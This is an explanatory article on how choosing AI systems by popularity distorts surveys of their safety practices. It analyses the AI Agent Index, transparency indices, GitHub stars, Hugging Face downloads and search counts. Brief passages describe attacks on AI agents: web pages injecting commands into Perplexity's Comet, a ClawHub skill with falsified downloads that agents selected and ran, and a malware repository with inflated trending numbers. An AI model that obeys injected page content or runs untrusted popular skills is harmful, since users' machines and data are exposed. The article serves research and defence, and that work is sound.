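# How choosing AI systems by popularity distorts research on their safety practices

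## What popularity-based sampling is and which questions it can answer

Popularity-based sampling means choosing which systems to study by how many people use them or how much attention they attract. Researchers who survey the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often work this way. They may want to know how many of the available chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents went through safety tests before release, but there are far too many to examine one by one. So they pick those with the most downloads, users, revenue or search interest, the highest developer valuations, or the most stars (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub). Depending on the question, treating the results as a description of AI systems in general can give an answer that is nearly right or one that is wrong by a factor of four.

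### Population, frame and sample

The population is every system that a conclusion is about, such as every AI system that the Canadian federal government uses. The sampling frame is the list from which a study draws its systems. For the Canadian government, the obvious frame is its public AI register, which lists 409 systems from 42 federal departments and agencies, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The sample is the set of systems that the researchers examine, such as fifty entries from that register. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, illustrate the same terms with a city's households, its phone book and a hundred numbers drawn from the book. A household without a phone belongs to the population but cannot enter the sample.

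A random sample cannot include anything missing from the sampling frame, however large the sample is. Baltes and Ralph quote one software study that picked thirty projects at random from a "top 500", so no project outside the 500 could appear in its sample. They also argue that representativeness, the degree to which a sample resembles its population, holds only for particular properties. A list of leading chatbots might reflect fairly well which countries chatbots come from but give a very poor idea of how many of them anyone has tested.

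An everyday example of popularity-based sampling is a tester taking the ten most-downloaded chatbots from a phone's app store. Researchers who study software repositories commonly rank projects by a single number, such as stars, and keep the top of the ranking (Gorostidi, Ait and colleagues, 2024, *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories*).

Cut-off sampling, an older term from official statistics, means studying only units above a size threshold. For example, a researcher might take every model with at least 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* explains that the ordinary estimates are biased because units below the threshold have no chance of being selected. A top-ten list is a cut-off sample in which size is measured by popularity. A researcher can also use popularity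 without a cut-off, by drawing systems at random and giving those with more downloads a higher chance of selection. Little-used systems then still have some chance of being selected.

Statistical offices have good reasons to use cutoff sampling, which leaves out businesses below a size threshold. They typically set the threshold so that the businesses above it make up at least a minimum share of the total (Polanec, Smith and Bavdaž, 2022, *Determination of the threshold in cutoff sampling using response burden*). Canada's monthly manufacturing survey, for example, left out the smallest establishments, which together made up 2% of each province's shipments. *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation* (Elisson and Elvers, 2001), which cites that survey, points out that ignoring small firms requires an assumption. Estimates of a total assume that these firms contribute almost nothing, while estimates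 of a growth rate assume that they grow as fast as the rest.

They also used Swedish data to test how well larger firms predict smaller ones, estimating the turnover of firms with 10 to 19 employees from the turnover per employee of firms with 20 to 49. In four of five industries, the simpler of their two methods came within about 8% of the true figure, but in leather it missed by 45%. They could measure these errors because tax records gave the true turnover. Researchers who study the twenty most popular AI agents seldom have comparable data on the others.

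### Why researchers choose by popularity

The main obstacle is that no complete list of AI systems exists. Baltes and Ralph note that there is no phone book for software projects or products. Governments could order their own departments to list the AI systems they use, but most have not. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In 35 of them the government used AI in at least one area, but only three reported a mandatory repository of uses, and ten more had one that depended on voluntary contributions.

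Where several lists do exist, they differ. For the Netherlands, Das and Guha compared a national register of 1,507 records with 168 records in a European collection, and could confirm only nine matches. They probably missed some, since the two lists name and divide systems differently, but they would have had to miss a great many for either list to be complete. The population itself also has no clear boundary. The European Commission concedes in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), that no exhaustive list of what counts as an AI system is possible.

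A study of a single platform can do better. Gorostidi and colleagues treat Hugging Face as a population to which researchers have full access. That is fair for questions about Hugging Face, but it does not help with a commercial chatbot whose developer has never put the model there.

Assessing every system would also take a great deal of time and money. Hugging Face had more than 950,000 public repositories by April 2024, counting datasets and demonstrations as well as models, and new models keep arriving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took a year to score the public disclosures of 13 companies. Testing models can be more expensive than reading disclosures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that, for models whose parameters anyone can download and alter, checking resistance to tampering is expensive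 because the tester has to retrain them.

Researchers study few systems because they lack lists and money, but this alone doesn't explain why they choose popular ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for choosing widely deployed agents, which is that they probably have the greatest effect. A flaw in an assistant with a hundred million users can hurt more people than the same flaw in one with a hundred users. This is a good argument for sampling by popularity when the question is about users, but researchers can also ask about other things.

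### Three questions and an invented case

The per-system question is what share of systems have some property, counting each system once. A regulator might ask it to estimate how many products would fail a proposed testing rule. The per-user question is what share of use involves systems with that property, weighting each system by its use. It is useful for finding out how well protected the public is on an ordinary day. The worst-case question is how bad the most dangerous systems are, however few people use them.

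Suppose there are exactly 1,000 AI systems, and that 20 of them have 90% of all use.

| Group | Systems | Share of use | Systems with safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 20 | 90% | 16 (80%) |
| Little-used | 980 | 10% | 196 (20%) |

A researcher examines the 20 popular systems, makes no mistakes, and reports that developers have safety-tested 80% of them. If tested and untested systems within each group have the same average use, the per-user answer is 90% of 80% plus 10% of 20%, or 74%. The researcher's figure is six percentage points above that, which is close enough for many purposes. The per-system answer is 21.2%, because developers have tested 16 of the popular systems and 196 of the other 980. The researcher's figure is almost 59 points above that, and studying the same 20 systems more carefully would not reduce the error.

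The good result for users could change sharply if one product dominates. If one of the four popular systems without tests has half of all use, the other 19 popular systems share 40%. If they share it evenly, the 16 tested ones account for about 34% of use. The little-used systems add 2%, so the per-user answer drops to roughly 36%, while a plain count of the popular sample still gives 80%. To answer the per-user question properly, a survey of popular systems has to weight each one by its use.

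Random selection has the opposite weakness. Random samples of 20 from the 1,000 systems would give the right per-system figure on average, but individual samples would vary considerably. About two-thirds of them would include none of the popular systems, and so would provide no data on 90% of use.

HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, is a similar case. Researchers at Google and UC San Diego reported in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) that most of the pages people visited were protected because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Adoption therefore looked higher when measured by visits than by sites. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) reports on both users and developers, using data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers for the former and surveys of servers for the latter. Similarly, *Longitudinal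 Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions* (2013) ranks advertising code in phone apps both by how many apps contain it and by how many times people have installed those apps.

Neither kind of counting can answer the worst-case question. In the invented case, the worst of all 1,000 systems must be at least as bad as the worst of the 20 popular ones, but the popular sample cannot show how much worse it is. If the most dangerous system is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, a sample of 20 has a one in fifty chance of including it, whether the researcher picks by popularity or at random. A system with very few users can still be dangerous if one of them wants help with a weapon and the system gives it. Download counts also do not measure the harm a model could do after someone has trained it further for a bad purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*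 (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment must examine the potential harm from such malicious fine-tuning for models that anyone can download.

Collections of incidents count events, so they can't replace a sample of systems. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Each record counts once, however many people or organisations the event affected. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects which kinds of disclosure the collection holds and doesn't estimate the risk of deploying an agent. It also doesn't measure the share of systems or of use that involves harm.

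The 980 little-used systems in the invented case are its long tail, the many systems that each have few users. The case also assumes that somebody knows of all 1,000 systems, whereas real populations include systems that a popularity ranking may never show. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only what still exists at the time of the study. For example, a chatbot that its maker withdrew last spring is absent from this autumn's ranking, whatever the reason for the withdrawal. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that built or configured it, such as a bank's assistant for its own staff. Such a system may be heavily used but have no public downloads.

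### Safety practice and safety disclosure

Another assumption in the example is that a researcher can see whether a developer has tested a system. Usually an outsider can see only whether the developer has published something about testing. Safety practice is what a developer does to make a system safe, and safety disclosure is what it publishes about that work. Most surveys of deployed systems can measure only disclosure.

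A company's disclosure score may not reflect its conduct at all. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored AI companies on how much they made public, gives the example of a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour. It would earn the point for wages, while a developer that paid $20 an hour but didn't disclose it would not. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same rule to hardware by requiring companies to state who owned the machines they trained on, even if they thought the answer obvious. The rule works well for measuring disclosure because anyone can repeat the scoring without guessing, but it also makes a low score poor evidence of bad conduct.

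Scores can change a lot while companies' practices stay the same. The average in this index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change in method that let companies release information in reports written for the index. In 2025, with revised indicators and a partly different set of companies, the average fell to about 40. We can't tell from these figures whether any model became safer or more dangerous.

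Disclosure still provides some evidence about safety practices. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that publishing safety practices can encourage developers to adopt better ones and keep to them, and allows outsiders to notice lapses. A detailed test report is fairly good evidence that a test took place, but silence is only weak evidence that none did. Staufer and colleagues account for this in their records by writing "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence.

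Confusing whether a system was tested with whether its tests were published matters more when popular developers publish more readily than obscure ones. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 systems, all 16 tested popular systems have public test reports but only 49 of the 196 tested little-used ones do. An outsider who read every public document would find tests for 80% of the popular systems, which is correct, but for only 5% of the others, when the true figure is 20%. The outsider would put the rate for the whole population at 6.5% instead of 21.2%, despite having checked all 1,000 systems rather than a sample.

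## How surveys of deployed AI systems choose what to include

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, catalogues 30 AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement. One of its main findings is that developers publish little about safety. Whether this holds for agents in general depends on how Staufer and colleagues chose these 30. They document the process in detail, including the wording of their searches, so readers can see where popularity affected the selection.

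### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

The researchers first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using their web research functions, which available AI agents were the most significant. In one follow-up, they asked Claude for every real-world example, open source or commercial, in any domain. In another, they told it to focus on agents that many people use or talk about, or that come from notable companies, and to hold specialised agents to an even higher standard. These searches produced 95 candidates. Popularity had therefore influenced the list before anyone applied a numerical threshold, and a model that searches the web probably also finds well-publicised products more easily than obscure ones.

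As a precaution, Staufer and colleagues consulted two experts on Chinese AI and compared their candidates with the previous edition, with a Princeton leaderboard of agents, and with AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. Many products in that directory may not be agents under a strict definition, so 95 candidates isn't necessarily too few. But large developers are well represented among the 95, with six candidates each from OpenAI and Google.

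To enter the index, a candidate had to pass all the agency tests, at least one impact test and all the practicality tests, as of 31 December 2025.

The agency tests cover what a system can do, regardless of its popularity. An agent must be able to do most of a task by itself, though it may still need the user for critical decisions. It must be able to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant reliably using outside tools at least three times on its own. It must also be able to change something, for example by writing files to a computer, rather than just converse, and to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

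The impact tests are where popularity becomes a formal requirement. An agent passes if it meets any one of these conditions:

- **Public interest:** at least 10,000 Google searches, or at least 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project.
- **Market significance:** a developer with a market capitalisation or private valuation of at least $1 billion.
- **Developer significance:** a developer that belongs to a named group. The groups are the companies in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the signatories of two sets of safety commitments, one international and one Chinese.

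Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, easily meets all of these criteria. It had 348,625 searches in its peak month and 50,700 stars, and investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. That valuation alone would have been enough, even for an Anthropic agent that nobody had heard of.

Suppose that two companies release equally good agents that book travel through a web browser, and each agent attracts 2,000 searches. One company is worth $5 billion and the other $50 million, and neither belongs to any of the named groups. Only the first agent passes the impact test, because of its developer's valuation. Searches and stars at least measure attention to the agent itself, though not its use, whereas valuation and group membership describe only the developer. The index is therefore a mix of popular products and products from prominent companies.

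Another problem with developer significance is that some of the named groups consist of companies that have already promised or done something about safety or disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on leading AI companies, describes the international commitments as pledges to develop safety frameworks. A company that signed them qualifies for the agent index, which then records whether the company has a safety framework. Similarly, companies in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index had agreed to disclose, since Wan and colleagues explain that it required them to submit reports on their own practices. Selecting companies through these groups probably makes developers look somewhat better than a neutral criterion would. The effect may be small, since many of these companies are also worth more than $1 billion and would have qualified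 anyway.

The practicality tests exclude several kinds of system, some of them very popular. An agent must be a publicly accessible product, which rules out limited pre-releases and agents that companies use only internally. It must work off the shelf for someone with no software engineering expertise, which rules out toolkits for building agents. And it must be able to perform general-purpose tasks, which rules out agents that only write code or analyse legal documents. This last test excludes GitHub Copilot, one of the best-known coding assistants, but not Claude Code, which can do many other tasks by writing code, despite its name and advertising. Staufer and colleagues added the general-purpose test to focus on agents with the broadest impact. This is a reasonable choice for a small team, but narrow agents can still do serious harm within their fields, and a survey with this rule can't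 detect that harm.

Some of the other 65 candidates were left out because the researchers combined entries where a company offered both a ready-made agent and a tool for building similar ones. The 65 omissions therefore don't show that two-thirds of known agents are too obscure, too specialised or too simple to qualify.

### What the findings apply to

The researchers tried to include every agent that met their criteria, so the 30 agents are closer to a census than to a sample. The population is narrow, covering only general-purpose agents that anyone could use off the shelf at the end of 2025 and that either attracted a lot of attention or came from a prominent developer. The data for this population look good. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, a second person reviewed every entry, and only 37 of the 1,350 entries had discrepancies that had to be settled by discussion.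 But the paper also presents its results as "ecosystem-wide trends", and some of them generalize beyond this population better than others.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, containment, the risks that the developer evaluated, the results of internal safety tests, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other entries (8%). Selection does not easily explain this difference, because both figures cover the same agents. Their developers describe prices, features and architecture much more readily than safety work.

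The 56% itself depends more heavily on which agents are in the index:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with agentic tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser-based agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate their work, typically have lower search volumes than consumer products, so the researchers would probably have included fewer of them if they had selected agents on search volume alone. With no enterprise agents, the overall figure would have been 66 of 136, or 49%, even if no developer had published anything more. The gaps also don't all reflect equally badly on developers, because one of the eight fields records known incidents, and an agent with no known incidents may have a gap there.

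The index documents less safety testing than these totals suggest. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of these had disclosed any safety evaluations of the agent itself. Testing the whole agent matters because a test of the underlying model may not reveal what happens when a developer gives that model tools, memory and permission to act.

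Including several products from one company can make safety frameworks look more common among developers than they are. These frameworks are documents in which a company sets out how it will manage risks from its AI, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The researchers found a reference to one for 15 of the 30 agents and no such documentation for ten. Their paper summarises this as half of agent developers publishing frameworks, but the 15 are agents, and some developers have several. At least four of the 30 are OpenAI products, for example, and one company-wide framework can be counted once for each of them. The share of developers with a framework could easily be lower than half. A rule that admits every qualifying product of a billion-dollar company makes this repetition more likely.

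Large AI companies also provided the fullest safety information. Staufer and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft as the most thorough, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Obscure developers may do worse than the index average, but the index has no data on agents that are both little known and from little-known developers, because every agent in the comparison had passed an impact test.

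Even within the index, prominent developers do not always disclose much about their agents, including how they were tested. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese AI company, and Manus, whose general-purpose agent is widely known, disclosed the least, each with information in only one of the eight fields. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, was among the most autonomous products in the index and gave users little opportunity to intervene while it carried out tasks. Yet the researchers found no safety evaluations of the agent and no third-party testing, although security researchers had reported several ways for a malicious web page to give it commands.

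The index also doesn't measure what share of agent use a safety framework covers. Its figure of "15 of 30" counts each agent once, however many people use it.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their criteria favour the most significant agents, which may limit how far the findings generalise, and that smaller or newer agents may be transparent in different ways or pose risks that the index doesn't capture. They add that the public interest measures favour consumer products over enterprise ones, and that the criteria overall favour well-funded companies and may disadvantage new and regional developers. They also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have understated what developers publish in other languages. These warnings describe the direction of the selection, but nobody can calculate the size of its effect from the 30 agents alone.

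### Why the two editions do not show a trend

The index's earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covers 67 systems as of the end of 2024. It set no minimum for searches, stars or company value. It drew systems from web searches, academic literature, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists, and included those that were sufficiently agentic and either open source or in use as products. Fame could still help a system that did not strictly meet these criteria. The index allowed exceptions, but in practice made them only for announced but unreleased systems from leading companies, such as OpenAI's o3.

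The resulting collection was quite different from the 2025 one. Academic groups had developed 18 of the 67 systems (27%), and 50 of the 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use. Many of the coding systems would not meet the 2025 requirement that agents be general-purpose. Conversely, Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because they judged it no more agentic than an ordinary chatbot, but the 2025 edition includes a watsonx agent.

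| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Popularity or prominence required | No | Yes, by at least one of three tests |
| Agents that only write code | Eligible | Excluded |
| Developers that responded to the researchers | 36% | 23% |
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Documented external safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

In the table, safety policies become more than twice as common in a year, while external testing stays about as common as before. The change in how systems were selected could account for much of the increase in policies. Casper and colleagues do not report how many of the 13 policies in 2024 belonged to academic systems. If none did, 27% of the 49 company systems already had a policy that year. If the 2025 selection criteria would have kept, say, 30 of the 67 systems from 2024, including all 13 with a policy, the 2024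 rate would have been 43%, and most of the apparent increase would disappear.

The same exercise makes external testing look worse. Most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing in 2024 came from a few large companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a prominence test keeps systems like these. If all six externally tested systems had been among the 30 kept, the 2024 rate would have been 20%, and the 2025 rate would be half of that. Both comparisons are invented, and I would use them only to show that the published percentages are compatible with progress, stagnation or decline.

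The researchers also changed the questions between the editions, keeping only nine fields unaltered, adding 16 and deriving another 16 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, according to the AI Agent Index website. The 2024 edition recorded a developer's safety or responsibility policies, while the 2025 edition recorded safety and trust frameworks, including company-wide ones. These categories overlap, but a document that counts under one may not count under the other.

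Selection may even explain the fall in the response rate. Both teams sent draft entries to developers for correction, and the response rate fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of academic groups, which had responded often in 2024. This explanation is plausible. If each of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition counts as one request, there were about 24 responses. If companies had responded at the 2025 rate of 23%, they would have supplied about 11 of these, and academic groups would have supplied the other 13, a response rate of roughly 70%. Companies may therefore have been no less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024.

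When fewer developers respond, safety information can also look scarcer than it is, because a developer that replies can point to a document the researchers missed. In 2025, developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Some safety entries may be blank because the researchers missed published information, although they also used a language model to check their work against primary sources.

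Establishing a real trend would require following the same systems from one year to the next, or using the same criteria and questions in both years. The 2025 design allowed the researchers to examine each agent in more depth because it included fewer of them, but it gave up comparability with 2024.

### Two indices that select companies

The latest editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index begin by selecting companies rather than products. Both concentrate on prominent developers, though neither uses a numerical popularity threshold.

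For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers of prominent foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. They looked for variety in company type, model type and region. They excluded developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. They also excluded universities and nonprofits because their practices differ from those of for-profit companies. Each company's entry covers one flagship model, chosen for the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its impact on society.

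Only seven of the 23 companies agreed to submit a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers then added six others that they considered too significant to omit. Anthropic and xAI were at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek were leading Chinese developers, Mistral represented Europe, and Midjourney represented image models. The ten companies left out include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part, so even very large companies could stay out by refusing.

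The final 13 are therefore a mix of volunteers and companies that the researchers chose for their importance. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the volunteers are unlikely to be typical. The mix also changed between editions, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The results cover what 13 major companies disclosed about their flagship models, but don't provide an estimate for the ten absent companies, for smaller developers or for the many products that other firms build on these models.

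The Future of Life Institute selects mainly by capability. Its Summer 2026 survey covers companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. The institute judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine companies are Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

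DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date. The institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research, and DeepSeek released V4 after that date. The regional rule has a similar effect, since it would guarantee a European company a place even if none were near the frontier. Mistral is the only European company among the nine. Such exceptions make the index more informative about individual companies, but because of them, an average over the nine would not be an average over the most capable developers.

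For the worst-case question, selecting by capability is better than selecting by popularity. The nine grades can inform a judgement about the companies at or near the frontier in the first half of 2026, but not about deployed AI products in general, or even the most widely used ones. Microsoft, for instance, is not among the nine and declined to take part in the transparency index, but its Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents, is one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index.

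## What stars, downloads, search counts and revenue measure

The AI Agent Index accepts searches, stars or company value as signs that an agent matters. These measures record different events, and none records a person using the agent. GitHub adds a star when somebody clicks a button, a server counts a download when a computer requests a file, and revenue rises when a customer pays. A popularity ranking is a good guide to use only if these events and actual use rarely occur without each other.

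### Stars

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a public repository without downloading or running it. In *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente asked people why they star repositories. They wrote to one recent stargazer from each of 4,370 repositories among the 5,000 most starred, and received 791 replies. About half (52.5%) said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again, and 36.7% were using it or had used it, with some people giving several reasons. One respondent had starred a project to try it later. The question was open-ended, so some users may not have mentioned their use, but a star is still weak evidence that someone has used a project.

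Projects also gain stars in bursts when they get publicity. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) describes one project that gained more than 1,800 stars and another that gained more than 1,300 in the weeks when the media covered them. People rarely remove stars, so a project can keep a high count for years after everyone has stopped using it.

Many users never star a GitHub repository, and a closed product may not have one. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored 50 AI agents on public signals and found a GitHub repository for only 35. The coding agent Devin had the third-best published result among 11 agents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. But it scored zero for adoption, which was calculated from stars, package downloads and installations in a code editor. *AgentPulse* treats such zeros as a limit of its measurements, but a researcher who sorted the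 agents by adoption would put Devin at the bottom.

It is also possible to buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity for signs of this. The archive held 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Their program looked for two patterns:

- **Low activity:** an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
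- **Lockstep:** a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts reaching each repository within 30 days.

A merchant with a limited number of accounts who has promised quick delivery will struggle to avoid both patterns. The program found 1.06 million suspected fake stars using the first pattern and 4.93 million using the second, in 26,254 repositories.

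Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so not every repository with fake stars had bought them. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspect stars, making up over half of that month's stars. Suspect stars also had to make up over 10% of the repository's stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspect stars from about 301,000 accounts.

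Nobody can tell whether a given star is fake by looking at it, so the researchers checked their results indirectly. The program detected 81% of 847 repositories in a known malware network. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random group with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were abnormal, though some may be false positives. The program ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspect stars, so it misses small purchases of fake stars.

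Most of the deleted repositories had names that offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that these were probably malware in disguise, although they could no longer examine the contents. In a sample of the repositories that had not been deleted, they classed 23% as spam or phishing. AI projects were the next largest category, at 17%, and many of these were start-up products or code for academic papers. A survey that selects AI systems by stars is therefore relying on them in one of the areas where people buy stars most.

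How much fake stars distort a sample depends on the star threshold for inclusion. In July 2024, one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign. But suspect stars never made up more than about 1% of a month's total, and only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns appear in the available records of GitHub's trending page. A study that includes every project with at least 50 stars could pick up many with fake stars, while a threshold in the tens of thousands, like that of the AI Agent Index, should exclude nearly all of them. Some could still pass, since one repository with a suspected campaign had about 29,000 stars.

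A package can climb a ranking on bought stars while its real use stays the same. If the stars attracted real users, the ranking would partly correct itself and researchers might have less of a problem, but Shen and Sood found no such effect in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). They chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random, asked acquaintances to star them, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25. Three months later they found no effect on downloads. In a second experiment they used a script to raise the median download count of other packages from about 20 to 100, and again found no effect on later downloads. These results are mildly reassuring for someone worried about malware, though the increases were small and larger ones might have worked.

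### Downloads

Hugging Face's download count for a model can rise without anyone downloading the model. A model's repository can contain many files, so the site counts requests for certain "query files", which by default are small configuration files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for one of these files counts, including HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without fetching the file itself. The site also counts all files in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, so a user who copies a repository of several GGUF files adds several downloads at once.

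Hugging Face counts repeat downloads of a model by the same user, and offers data on unique downloaders only as an add-on to a business plan. For datasets, it counts all files requested from one internet address within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. A model and a dataset with 10,000 downloads each may therefore have had very different numbers of visitors.

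Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. If a software company tests its code automatically 200 times a day, and each test loads a small language model on a clean machine, the company adds at least 6,000 downloads in 30 days, even if nobody reads the model's output. A hospital that downloads another model once and keeps a copy on its own server, where 5,000 staff use it, may add only one. Lambert and Brand (2026) describe both problems in *The ATOM Report*, a study of about 1,500 open language models. Automated builds, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, especially for small models, while the counts miss use through cloud services and within large organisations that store their own copies. Other people also upload converted copies of popular models under their own names, and downloads of those copies do not count towards the original.

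Small models could have a large effect on download counts. In February 2026, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, roughly as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Many of these downloads may reflect real use, because small models are cheap to run. But small models are also convenient for automated tests, and the public count includes both kinds of download without distinguishing them.

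Lambert and Brand still consider downloads a reasonable guide to broad trends, because the other usage data they found are strongly correlated with them. Chinese open models overtook American ones in 2025 both in downloads and on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and records how much text they process. This is a fair reason to use downloads to compare regions, but a weaker one for using them to choose individual systems. Qwen had by far the most downloads, with 942 million by March 2026, but DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic that January, at 31%. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads and an OpenRouter share of zero. This is partly because the OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, while the downloads include those from years when Llama was more popular. Even so, a researcher choosing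 three model families to test would have good reason to include Llama based on downloads, but none based on OpenRouter share.

The counter can also miss downloads. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that downloads of a model by direct link and through Hugging Face's own software were not counted. The publisher then added a dummy configuration file, and downloads of that file were counted. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, is about all-time totals that fell, possibly because the site corrected them. Neither thread shows how common these problems are, but a study that ranks models by downloads should at least record the date and keep a copy of the figures.

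Even a genuine installation may lead to very little use. In *Sovereignty of the People* (2016), Sigg, Lagerspetz and colleagues studied records from 339,842 Android devices between 2012 and 2015. On average, apps lost 70% of their users within a week of first use, while the 100 most popular apps lost 45%. If AI apps behave similarly, installation counts overstate continuing use more for obscure products than for popular ones.

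Download counts can also be easy to fake. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort reported a flaw in ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", which are instructions that tell an AI agent how to do particular tasks. *Hijacking trust* describes how Silverfort's researchers published a skill and added thousands of false downloads, which took it to the top of its category. Over the next six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities. The skill only reported basic details about the computers it ran on, but an attacker's version could have done much worse. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of the report.

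False downloads attracted real users in this case, unlike in Shen and Sood's experiment, probably because the inflation was far larger and ClawHub placed skills with more downloads higher in its search results. An OpenClaw agent, the kind ClawHub serves, also picked the skill when the researchers asked it to choose one. A survey of the most popular skills that week would have correctly called this one widely used, but only because somebody had already falsified its popularity.

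Checking a second measure does not always help, because an attacker can inflate both. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI model. The repository had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and noted that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two automatically generated styles (HiddenLayer, 2026, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*). Hugging Face removed the repository. A sample drawn from the trending list while the repository was in first place would have included it, but one based on several months of downloads probably would not.

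### Search interest

A search count records how often people type a name into a search engine. Those people may be customers, journalists, students, investors or people who have just heard about a scandal. A regular user might search for a chatbot every morning to reach its login page, or never search for it because they have saved the address. An advertising campaign or automated queries could raise the count without adding any users.

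Search counts understate the use of agents built into larger products. If an office suite included an agent as a button in its word processor, millions of people could use the agent without knowing its name, and anyone who wanted help would probably search for the name of the suite. A stand-alone agent with far fewer users could easily have more searches, because people have to find its website to use it.

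Search counts also understate the use of business products. If a bank buys an agent for 20,000 employees, a few managers may search for it while they compare suppliers, and the employees then open it from the bank's internal website. If 20,000 individual customers used the product instead, each would have to find it themselves.

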